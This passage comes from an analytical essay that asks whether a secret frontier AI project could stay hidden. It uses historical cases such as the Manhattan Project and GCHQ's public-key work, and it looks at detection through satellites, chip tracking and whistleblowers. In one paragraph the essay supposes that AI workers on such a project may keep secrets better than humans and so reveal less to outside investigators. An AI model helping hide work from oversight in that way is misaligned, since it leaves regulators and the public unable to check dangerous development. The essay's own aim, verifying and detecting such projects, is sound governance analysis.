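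*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, but Llama-3.1-405B is about 40 times that size. The paper says it's unclear how far developers using such methods can keep up with the largest companies. Spreading the work across sites also involves more landlords, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal the project.

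A secret project may be easiest to hide in a data centre that everyone knows about. A satellite image shows how much heat a building gives off, but not which model its chips are training. Epoch often doesn't know who uses a site, and marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as speculative. A company with a million chips could train a model on an eighth of them for 100 days, and to outsiders this would look like any other work. If the company is already a known AI developer, the result is just an unreleased model. But if a government arranged the same thing with a domestic cloud company, the whole project might be secret even though the building was in a public database.

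### Large secrets and small ones

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual proof that a government can hide an enormous project. It employed more than 100,000 people at once, cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars and built whole towns, yet most Americans first heard of it when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. Wartime censorship helped keep it secret, and there were no satellites to photograph its factories.

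The Manhattan Project did not stay secret from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, separately passed on details of the plutonium bomb. There were also signs that could be noticed without spies. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A project can therefore be unknown to the public while a rival government knows a great deal about it. If a secret AI project of this size exists, foreign intelligence services may well know about it and have their own reasons for saying nothing.

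The discovery of public-key cryptography at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, is the best example of a small project kept secret. Public-key cryptography lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a shared key, and much of the internet's security depends on it. GCHQ researcher James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ kept the discovery from the public until 1997. The work required a few mathematicians and no factory that a satellite could have seen.

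But GCHQ lost its lead long before the secret came out, because researchers in the United States published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977 without knowing of the British work. A small team could likewise find a much better way to train AI and tell nobody, but thousands of other researchers are looking for one too. Unlike the mathematicians at GCHQ, the team would also need chips to turn its idea into a capable system.

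More recent cases show how secret construction is discovered. In *Eyes in the Sky*, Korda (2026) describes how open-source researchers discovered 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the International Atomic Energy Agency with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities in the early 2000s, although an Iranian exile group had publicly named the site at Natanz before inspectors first visited it. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these cases, because the number of projects still hidden is unknown.

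### Relying on people to talk

Recent proposals for verifying AI treaties rely on people to reveal work that satellites can't detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews could add confidence that no secret work is under way, and rates this as highly feasible within a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests paying whistleblowers, but recognises that governments may see this as bribing citizens to betray their country. It also argues that people on a secret project may fear what they are building.

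For research that uses little hardware, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes anonymous reporting channels, interviews with staff and international search warrants. It suggests that monitoring published research might catch people who break the rules openly, which would not help detect a team that publishes nothing.

Information leaks even from Chinese projects. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* attributes reports of a planned site of about one gigawatt to people familiar with the project, not to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company behind it. The reports appeared more than a year before the site was due to start work. However, a military project would have stricter rules and harsher punishments than this commercial one.

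*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* raises a newer problem. If AI systems take over most of the research, a project needs fewer people, and AI workers may keep secrets better than humans do. Project staff, now one of the best sources of evidence, would then reveal less. But the project would also need more chips to run the AI workers, which would make it easier to find in other ways.

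### Which secret projects are plausible

An unknown private company is very unlikely to have a system far more capable than the public ones. It would have had to raise billions of dollars, buy or rent 100,000 chips or more, and hire experienced researchers without any investor, supplier or former employee disclosing it. It would also have a strong commercial reason to sell the system.

A secret government project that is far ahead through scale alone is also unlikely. A state can hide the budget and lie about what a building is for, but it can't easily hide hundreds of thousands of chips and several hundred megawatts of power use from rival states that are looking for them. Those states might find out about the project before the public does.

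Nobody can currently rule out a state project with 10,000 to 100,000 chips in a disguised building, a secret run inside a known company's data centre, or a small team with an unpublished method. But the fact that such a project could stay hidden is not evidence that one exists, and smaller projects would need a larger breakthrough to be far ahead. Anyone who claims that a hidden project is far ahead should be able to say which kind they mean and why its method would be so much better than everyone else's.

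Several observations would make a secret project more likely:

- Investigators find 100,000 or more missing chips that seem to have gone to one buyer.
- A site with the cooling and steady power use of a large data centre has no plausible owner or customer.
- Many leading researchers in one country stop publishing and leave their jobs without appearing anywhere else, as Flyorov noticed with the physicists.
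- Someone produces results, such as verified proofs or unusually skilled cyberattacks, that no known system or group of people could plausibly have produced.

A public demonstration that a few thousand chips can train a leading model, or a distributed run that matched the largest data centres, would make small secret projects more plausible, even if it revealed nothing about any particular one. Reliable tracking of every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site would make them less plausible, because a hidden project would have to rely on chips made before the tracking began, which would gradually break down or become obsolete.
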